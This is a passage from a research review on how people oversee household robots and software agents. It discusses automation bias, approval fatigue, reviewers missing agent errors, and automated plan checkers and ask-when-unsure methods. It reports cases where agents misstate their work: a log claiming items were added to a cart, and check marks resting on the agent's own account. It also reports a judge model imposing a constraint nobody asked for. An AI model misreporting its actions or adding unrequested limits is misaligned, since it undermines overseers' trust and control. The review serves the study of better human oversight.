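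Participants had training and feedback that robot owners rarely get. The students first watched about 20 minutes of instruction, did 20 practice missions without the aid, and learned about the display. After every mission they found out whether the Recommender had been right. The convoy operators trained for about 90 minutes and had to pass a test. An owner who approves a faulty plan may never find out that it was faulty, for instance if the arm happens to miss the jar.

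The participants in Western Australia also had all the information they needed to check the advice. The storm was always on the map, and a careful person with enough time could catch every fault. But a robot's object list can omit a jar that the reviewer has no way of seeing. The first convoy experiment gives some idea of how people do when they lack information. Those who saw neither the state of the detour nor the agent's reason caught only 46% of the bad suggestions.

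Most of the Western Australian participants could give the task their full attention. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier work by the same group, transparency didn't make up for the harm done by a second task or by time pressure. An owner who is cooking when the robot asks for approval has both a second task and time pressure.

Some household faults should be easier to catch, however. An owner who looks at a mask over the wrong mug doesn't have to weigh three scores and adjust them for the weather, so the detection rate might well be higher than 73%. The fault in the order of the steps is more like the vehicle task.

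Factories are probably closer to these experiments than homes are. An employer can train operators, tell them afterwards which plans were faulty, and have the software prepare an alternative plan. The participants here were mostly students, but Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in realistic settings, such as ship navigation and nuclear plant control, have generally found that transparency helps too. Those experts were often supervising a running system and stepping in when necessary, rather than approving one proposal at a time. An important difference is that faulty plans would be rarer in a factory, which would soon stop using a robot that made a mistake in every fourth plan.

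## Automation bias and the review of software agents

The vehicle experiments measured how often people reject bad advice. They provide less evidence about what happens when the software gives no advice about a problem, as with the jar that the kitchen robot leaves off its list. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka treats both situations as sources of automation bias. An *omission error* happens when an automated aid fails to point out a problem and the person doesn't notice it either, as when an owner overlooks the missing jar. A *commission error* happens when someone follows the aid without checking it or despite contradictory information, as when an owner approves the mask over the white mug.

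### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka had 80 students each complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these 100 events occurred. They knew the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

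The aid displayed nothing for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (The report's text puts the first group's accuracy at 65%, but its own average works out at 59%.)

The aid also displayed six wrong instructions, for example to respond to a gauge that was in its normal range. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

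The students didn't think the aid was perfect. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, and it was actually right 94% of the time. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors, while those who felt it had taken over some of their responsibility tended to make more. These are only correlations among 39 people.

Students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A robot's display could similarly make its owner better at catching faults overall but worse at catching those the display doesn't show.

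These students had to monitor gauges while steering, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. A robot that waits for approval at least gets its owner's attention before acting, but it directs that attention to the tablet rather than to the jar on the counter.

In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Pairs and students working alone did not differ significantly in how many errors they made. The averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. If each member of a pair had independently overlooked about 31% of the events that the aid missed, both would have overlooked only about 10%. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, which may partly explain why pairs did no better.

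Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions didn't help either, nor did telling students in training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions.

### Attention and the cost of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and research on complacency, which roughly means monitoring an automated system too little. They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A student who is steering has to look away from the target to check a gauge, and the aid makes that check seem unnecessary.

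According to the review, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the students who had learned about commission errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Paying less attention to a reliable system can also be a sensible choice. Suppose a check takes c seconds and catches a fault with probability D, a plan is faulty with probability p, and a missed fault takes H seconds to put right. On average, checking saves time only if

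p × D × H > c

In an invented example, a check takes 20 seconds and catches 70% of faults, and each missed fault takes ten minutes to clean up. The check saves more time than it takes if more than one plan in 21 is faulty. If only one in 100 is faulty, the owner spends 20 seconds checking each plan to save an average of about four seconds of cleanup.

High reliability and rare faults both mean a low p. Workload probably lowers D, and it raises c because an owner who is cooking has to leave the stove. Finding a fault is less useful if correcting it takes effort.

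Few owners would work this out, and those who tried couldn't do so accurately. They don't know how often the robot is wrong, and a plan that will break a jar may look just like one that won't. If a fault could injure someone, H is so large that checking is worthwhile even when faults are very rare. But most checks find nothing, which teaches owners to stop checking. This fits the drop in detection from 76% to 65% among vehicle operators with a more reliable aid.

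### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the effort of correcting mistakes affects checking in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control the mistakes. Participants had to decide whether each figure was correct, and half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

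Participants who had to supply a correction missed more of the errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a model that accounted for age and other characteristics found no difference. The extra work seems to have changed how readily they rejected figures more than how well they could tell wrong figures from correct ones.

A designer shouldn't be too reassured by the unchanged accuracy. If a missed fault can break something and a false alarm only wastes a few seconds, a change that leads to more missed faults and fewer false alarms makes the outcome worse. On the kitchen tablet, having to redraw the mask before rejecting it may make an owner more likely to approve it.

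The kind of error made a much bigger difference than the extra work:

| Error in the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke a rule about what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

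Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Someone who accepted every table would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected every table would have scored 57%, so an accuracy of 66% to 68% is only modestly better than rejecting everything.

The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this made no clear difference to how participants judged the other seven. Three correct figures in a row evidently aren't enough to make people careless, though a few hundred might be. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect either.

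Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics more often rejected correct figures. People who buy a household robot probably view AI more favourably than average, so they may miss more of its mistakes than a random sample would.

### Letting people edit the plan

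Software agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, for example by operating a web browser or a payment system. Some show a plan before acting, much as the kitchen robot does. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model much weaker than those in current agents.

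About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the agent started. The others saw the same plan but couldn't change it. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. In the table, ranges cover the two groups in each condition. The last column is for participants who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

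| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | Average rating when users could edit | Users who distrusted the unedited plan | Correct results without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 3–6% | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 13–16% | 98% |
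| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 19% | 6% |

Editing lowered the plans' average rating from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. It improved the currency plan, but it made all three perfect plans worse and lowered the rating of the TV repair plan. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the editing buttons most often to delete steps, which may be how some necessary details were lost. Letting people edit plans had no consistent effect on whether the agent completed the tasks correctly.

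The fault in the currency plan was much like the ordering fault in the kitchen. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. A person could have carried out that step without trouble, but this agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but at least 80% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Among those who could edit it, the agent got the right result only 10% to 13% of the time.

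He et al. call trust calibrated if a person trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts one with a lower rating. Calibration was about 50% whether or not people could edit the plans. On average, participants distrusted 13% of the flawed unedited plans and 13% of the perfect ones, so their trust didn't distinguish between the two.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the question was whether carrying out the plan could give a correct result, and the flawed credit card plan usually did. The trip plan was perfect, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have caught by reading the plan. Participants who could check each action raised the success rate from about 6% to 23%, the clearest benefit of user involvement in the experiment.

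*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites other research in which experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The trip to Japan shows that relying on a plan this way can go badly wrong, even without a robot arm whose actions don't match its own text.

### Reviewing what an agent has done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone.

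In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times. Participants noticed three times but still didn't get the right answer.

Another participant was ordering a pizza with some extras. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser next to it showed only two. An owner comparing a robot's object list with the counter would also have the correct information in view.

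In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The summaries covered different tasks, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' written explanations are stronger evidence, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The flowchart encouraged this by showing sensible steps but not how badly the agent had carried them out. A robot's symbolic plan is also a list of sensible steps, so it may reassure people in the same misleading way.

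The third study tested a new interface, built around the checklist, against a version of the original one. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall, they judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two decisions out of 48.

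Those two decisions came from the right answers, of which participants rejected an average of two with the old interface and none with the new one. They caught an average of 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. In the Western Australian vehicle experiments, fuller explanations also reduced false alarms without improving detection.

Participants were also more confident in their mistakes with the new interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. There were only 11 missed errors per interface, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. These were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a check mark.

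The last two studies tested review after the agent had finished, when people could examine the result. A reviewer approving a robot's plan has no result to examine yet. Even with the result, people in the third study missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Defects that trigger no warning

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

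Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They had to deal with the visible failures because they couldn't hand in a task until the checks passed. The contrast between silent defects and visible failures is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design, but the 39% is still a useful measure of how often people find a fault when nothing prompts them.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each review got, which few of the robot studies did.

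| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways.) The biggest drop came between the first two rows. Nearly everybody checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code. Of the five conditions for a catch, they failed the one about looking in the right place. When people had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

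Participants left a silent defect unresolved in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking an owner "Are you sure?" would not have helped here, just as it didn't with the capture-the-flag rules. The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

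Beginner Python programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. An owner who has used a robot for a year may therefore be no better at reviewing its plans than a new owner, unless they have also learned what the robot can and can't do.

People may relax soon after they see a failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a robot's obvious mistake would make its owner more careful for about one more plan.

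Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterward. Practice may explain part of the gain, but this feedback plausibly helped.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

Developers don't need an experiment to record how often users approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. This is plausible given what is known about habituation, but a high approval rate alone is poor evidence of approval fatigue.

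If a fraction p of requests is faulty, and the reviewer has a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F, the approval rate is

A = p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The table compares a perfect reviewer with the hypothetical reviewer from section 1, who catches 60% of faults and wrongly stops 10% of sound plans.

| Share of requests that are faulty | Perfect reviewer approves | Invented reviewer approves | Someone who never reads approves |
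|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 89.5% | 100% |

When faults are rare, the perfect reviewer approves almost every request and is hard to distinguish from someone who never reads them. The mediocre reviewer has the lowest approval rate of the three, so might seem the most careful.

A rate that rises as users gain experience is just as ambiguous. Users may have stopped reading, but the agent may also have improved, or users may have learned which tasks it handles well and given it fewer of the others. They may have stopped rejecting sound plans, as vehicle operators did when they had a fuller explanation. Some may now check later instead. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and then review the result.

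Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake or when the system had done well so far. Some did this knowingly. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, for instance when they discovered that an article cited by the AI didn't exist. An approval log wouldn't show which had happened, because the user clicks to approve either way.

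To show that people were careless, a developer would need to know which of the approved requests were faulty, then compare how often people approved faulty and sound requests. Reading time alone wouldn't be enough evidence. Approving a long plan half a second after it appears is suspicious, but Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total time people spent and their accuracy.

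Even ambiguous evidence of this kind would be useful for robots. The robot experiments in earlier sections lasted a single session or a few tasks, so they can't show how an owner's approvals change over months.

### What changes when the agent can move things

People reviewing software agents often have more time than a robot's owner would. Participants in the third browser study took nearly four minutes per answer, and programmers who found a silent defect spent almost eleven minutes on the task. Putting a mug in the fridge by hand takes well under a minute. An owner who had to review the plan for four minutes would do better to put the mug away themselves, so a checkpoint for small household jobs has to take only a few seconds.

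Mistakes in software are also usually easier to undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. Payments and deleted data are exceptions, and mistakes with them can be much worse than a broken jar. Some physical mistakes are just as easy to reverse, since the owner can take the guest's mug back out of the fridge. But a smashed jar can't be restored, so catching the fault afterwards, which is what most of the browser and programming tasks tested, doesn't help.

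The robot's owner has one advantage over the programmer, because the owner can compare the display with the scene. The owner only has to look at the mask to find the wrong mug, whereas the programmer had to think of testing a refund to find the billing defect. Beck and colleagues' participants were likewise much better at catching errors that they could find by comparing a figure with a table than errors that required them to apply a rule. The ordering fault is closer to the errors that required a rule.

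But a visible scene helps only if people look at it. In Skitka's study, students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid's wrong instructions, yet followed those instructions about two-thirds of the time.

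## Automated checks, selective questions and other aids to the reviewer

Reviewers in the robot-plan and vehicle experiments often missed a quarter or more of the faults, so designers have looked for ways to help them. Software can check the plan first, and the robot can ask questions when it is unsure or warn the reviewer when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. The interface can also prompt people to check more carefully. Researchers have tried only some of these aids with robots.

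| Aid | What researchers tested it on | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that checks the plan's text | Written household plans | None |
| Simulator with a language-model judge | Simulated copies of real scenes | Some watched the simulations |
| Questions when the robot is unsure | Real robots | Researchers assumed correct answers |
| Warnings when an assumption fails | A real mobile robot | 186 watched videos |
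| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Choosing ingredients on a computer | 199 |
| Explanations that are quick to check | Mazes on a computer | 731 |
| Planted test faults | X-ray images of luggage | Security screeners |

### Software that checks the plan

A program can check a plan against a table of preconditions, but somebody has to write the table. A language model can try to do the same job from general knowledge. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, combine one with temporal logic, the kind of notation used for the capture-the-flag rules:

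1. A language model translates the task into a formula. Making tea becomes F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve), where F means that something happens at some point.
2. A program checks that the formula is well formed and, if it isn't, has the model try again up to three times.
3. The model goes through the plan one action at a time, looking at the neighbouring actions and the terms in the formula. It keeps the action, moves it, removes it or adds a missing step.
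4. The system repeats this until the plan stops changing.

In the paper's example, a plan has two steps for pouring the tea but none for adding a tea bag. The system removes the second pouring step and adds the missing one.

The tea formula doesn't specify the order of steps, so a robot could satisfy it by serving the tea before heating the water. The language model has to supply what the formula leaves out, and the results suggest that the formula contributes very little. In this test, a very small model wrote the plans and Anthropic's Claude checked them.

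| Average per plan | Order errors | Missing actions | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Check without the formula | 9.8 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Full system | 9.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 |

The drop in order errors is large but hard to interpret because of the scoring. Grigorev and colleagues compared each action with the one in the same position in a reference plan, so one missing step near the start can make every later action count as out of order. The checked plans still lacked about ten required actions each, and a robot would probably have failed with most of these plans. When the very small model also did the checking, missing actions rose to 11.2 per plan.

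The system might not catch the ordering fault on the kitchen tablet, because its prompt contains the task and the actions but doesn't describe the robot's hands. The researchers acknowledge that it needs a better way to match plans to what a robot can do.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models, rather than logic, to check and revise plans. The judge flags unnecessary or missing steps and gives a reason for each, then the planner revises the plan. They repeat this for up to five rounds. The researchers tested the method on 1,408 actions from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out by controlling a simulated robot, and marked the wrong steps by hand.

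| Judge | Planner | Wrong steps flagged (recall) | Flags that were justified (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |

The paper's summary reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no pair achieved both. For every 100 wrong steps, the pair in the first row would flag 90, along with about 22 good steps. Gemini would do clearly better, flagging 89 wrong steps and about one good step. A simple rule-based program, judging each plan once, found only 22% of the wrong steps.

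These rates are higher than those of most human reviewers in earlier sections, but the faults were different. Many were clumsy moves by the people controlling the robot, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, and the aim was to clean up training data. The judges also made mistakes that would matter in a home. When the task was to set a table, one judge removed the step of picking up the second plate because it looked like a repeat of the first. The plan needed three rounds or fewer in 96.5% of cases, but this shows only that the judge had no further objections.

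PerceptTwin, the system that turns a robot's map into a simulation, also checks plans without a person. A language model first identifies which skills apply to each object, such as opening for a fridge. The simulator then runs the plan and returns an error message if a precondition is false. If the plan runs to the end, a second language model, again called the judge, compares text descriptions of the scene from before and after the run. It labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason, and the planner can revise the plan up to five times.

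Gauthier and colleagues tested this on five tasks with blocks and vegetables, with five runs of each. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 24% with its first plan to 88% after feedback. GPT-5 Mini rose from 8% to 48%, and GPT-5 Nano from 0% to 12%. The hardest task, slicing two vegetables and putting them in a cooler, takes at least 17 steps. GPT-5 failed all five runs of it with its first plan but succeeded in four of five after feedback.

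The judge also flagged plans seven times for using a knife close to a person, a hazard that a table of preconditions would not have caught. The researchers checked its final verdicts on these tasks by hand and found them accurate. Before reaching those verdicts, it twice rejected a plan on the assumption that a tower of blocks had to stand inside a box, which nobody had asked for.

The gain is impressive, but part of it probably came from the simple error messages. The planner's original design didn't use preconditions, and the success rates don't separate the effect of the messages from that of the judge. Success was also measured in the simulator. Building a simulation of about 30 objects took around five minutes with ready-made models and an hour with models generated from the robot's pictures, so the owner of a kitchen robot would want the robot to build the scene in advance.

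### What the checkers miss when the scene description is wrong

All three checkers judge a plan from a description of the scene or task, without observing the real counter. Gauthier and colleagues build their simulation entirely from the robot's map. If the robot hasn't detected the jar, the simulated counter has no jar, and the simulated arm passes without a collision through the space where the real jar stands. If the map labels the guest's mug as the owner's, the judge finds the expected label in the fridge and approves the plan.

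Like the table of preconditions, PerceptTwin would therefore catch the kitchen plan's ordering fault but probably miss the other two. This usefully complements human review, since people seem to find the ordering fault hard to spot and the wrong mug fairly easy.

It also means a checker's score on plans overstates how much it protects the owner. Suppose 40% of faulty plans come from a wrong scene description and the software catches 90% of the others. It then catches only 54% of all faulty plans. A second language model checking the first wouldn't help with the 40% caused by wrong descriptions if both models received the same description.

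The simulator adds its own errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a simulated test guarantees nothing about the physical outcome until someone has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes.

### Robots that ask only when they are unsure

If a robot can identify its doubtful choices, the owner needs to review only those. A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide by itself, because a model that reports 90% confidence may be right far less often. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that addresses this problem with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many possible answers to keep.

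KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. The system keeps every option above a threshold, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration cases in which the researchers know the correct action. In an invented example with nine cases, the model gave the correct action these probabilities:

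0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.10

The score of each case is one minus this probability, so a high score means that the model did badly. Let N be the number of cases and ε the share of failures the designer will accept. The system sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 9 and ε = 0.2, k is 8. The eighth score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.35. For "put my mug in the fridge", it might then do the following:

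| Probability of blue mug | Probability of white mug | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Both | Asks which mug |
| 0.92 | 0.05 | Blue | Takes the blue mug |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | White | Takes the white mug without asking |

The method works because the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks when added to the other nine. In eight of those ranks the score is no higher than 0.65, so the options kept include the correct action at least 80% of the time. This *coverage guarantee* holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off, although a worse model keeps more options and so asks more often.

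The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the calibration cases, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors in perception or in the person's answers.

The guarantee also applies to all requests together, including those where the robot asks for help. If a robot is allowed to fail on 15% of requests, asks about half of them and gets all of those right, it could still be wrong on about 30% of the requests it carries out without asking, which nobody reviews.

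In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and completed 76% of its tasks, compared with 51% when it never asked. A robot arm that sorted food according to a person's preferences completed 74% of its tasks, up from 38%, but asked at least once in 92% of trials. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot might ask less often. The researchers assumed the answers were always correct, so they count as oracle corrections.

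A question makes the reviewer's job easier because it shows that there is a doubt and which options to compare. An owner who reads "the blue mug or the white one?" no longer has to notice a possible mistake unprompted. This resembles the experiment in which participants knew that the robot had missed one of three objects.

Later systems adapt the same basic idea. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to suit conformal prediction. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model compare descriptions of the outcomes with the instruction. If several outcomes are plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the arm and learns from the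 correction.

Their system also has the model list what the user might mean before it judges the movements. Without that list, if the user asked for a block to be put in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and all ten of the model's options used the right-hand hole, the model would choose that hole confidently, even though it would be wrong for a left-handed user. On a real arm, the calibrated system with questions succeeded on ambiguous instructions 15 percentage points more often than an earlier system that relied on the model's judgement, a difference of three successes in 20 trials.

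### A confidently wrong robot doesn't ask

The main weakness of this approach appears in the third row of the mug example, where the robot is wrong but has no uncertainty to report.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found this pattern in a puzzle task without a robot. A person described a piece, and an OpenAI model tried to pick it out of 24. Adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty. A model often put most of its confidence in the wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones. A robot could make the same mistake with two similar mugs on a counter. When working from images, the three models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns.

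Asking the same model several times doesn't solve the problem either. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, took ten answers from each model about whether an instruction was clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. All ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and its settings. Derner therefore combined the answers with separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk to estimate a probability for each condition.

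CATWAY then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, using costs that the operator sets:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. Carrying it out has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, asking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and refusing has an expected loss of 3.6. The robot therefore asks, even though it is fairly sure the instruction is clear. Weighing mistakes by their severity is an improvement in principle over KnowNo, which uses the same threshold whether the robot risks picking the wrong mug or doing something dangerous.

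On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the model simply chose what to do. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household and new robot tests. But it acted at once on only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simpler method, and needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. Derner tested only written decisions by small models, without a robot.

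Derner also notes that the conformal guarantee doesn't hold for a new kind of task. But a conformal rule did about as well as CATWAY in two new robot settings, so performance doesn't necessarily suffer without the guarantee.

A robot could instead act but report its uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice. About 42 people saw each version.

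| What people received | Wrong choices not accepted | Right choices not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 22% | 21% |
| A precise description of the piece | 43% | 21% |
| Description, with doubt expressed on some wrong choices | 64% | 26% |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 50% | 40% |
| Usual message and a view of the board | 70% | 35% |

With the usual message, people couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. When the message described the piece precisely, they caught nearly twice as many wrong choices, with no more false alarms. This is good evidence for showing PickUp(white_mug) instead of PickUp(mug).

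The third row shows even better results, but there the researchers placed the doubts knowing which choices were wrong. When the doubts came from the model's own uncertainty, detection was 7 points higher than with the description alone, and false alarms were 18 or 19 points higher. People reacted sensibly to the model's doubts, which were in the wrong places.

### Warnings when an assumption fails

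A robot can also check the conditions its plan depends on. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (*Reactive or Proactive?*, 2024) added "assumption checkers" to a mobile robot that fetched screws for a gearbox kit. The robot ran a behaviour tree, which breaks a task into subtasks and actions. Before, during and after those actions, the checkers tested conditions such as whether the camera image was up to date. If a condition was not met, the robot could explain the problem before trying an action that was likely to fail.

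The researchers filmed three problems: an empty screw bin, a bin that somebody moved while the robot was looking for screws, and a kit tray out of reach. Each of 186 people watched three videos, one with each kind of message, and then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

| Robot's message | Empty bin | Moved bin | Tray out of reach | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task failed | 24% | 59% | 33% | 3.7 |
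| Which action failed | 38% | 57% | 39% | 4.1 |
| Which assumption failed | 63% | 73% | 81% | 4.5 |

The percentages are the share of people who identified the cause. People also preferred the assumption messages (127 of 186) and thought their timing was more appropriate. These messages came earlier and gave the actual reason, so the study can't separate the benefit of an early warning from that of a better explanation. Even when the robot named the problem, a fifth to a third of viewers, or slightly more, chose another cause.

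The study doesn't show whether people spot faults without help, because something went wrong in every video and the robot always announced it. It also includes no false warnings. Correct explanations do matter for the last condition for a catch, because an owner who knows the tray is too far away can move it.

The researchers inserted the checkers by hand, so the robot can't warn about an assumption that nobody listed. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses a language model to find the assumptions instead. The model picks out guesses in its own reasoning, such as "the apple might be in the kitchen", and plans for the case where each is true and the case where it is false. This still depends on the model identifying a guess as a guess. If it treats the white mug as its owner's without marking that as a guess, it won't plan for the mug belonging to someone else.

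### Does an automated check make the person check less?

A green tick beside a plan gives the owner a reason not to read it, and an owner whose robot usually asks when it's unsure will be reassured when it doesn't ask. None of the studies of plan checkers measured how carefully people review plans that the software has already passed, but related evidence suggests that they would be less careful. In Skitka's study, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to report than students without an aid did. The redesigned agent trace, which had green check marks, made people more confident when they were wrong.

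Whether this matters depends on how much the software catches. Let A be the share of faults that the software catches, and D′ the share of the remaining faults that the person catches. Together they catch

A + (1 − A) × D′

Suppose a person alone catches 60% of faults. Software is then added that catches 80%, and the person relaxes and catches only 30% of the faults it misses. Together they catch 86%, up from 60%.

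But for faults that come from a wrong scene description, A is close to zero, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. With these invented numbers, the combination has a higher overall catch rate unless such faults make up more than about 46% of the total. A higher overall rate can still leave the owner worse off if the software prevents many plans that would merely have got stuck while the person misses more jars.

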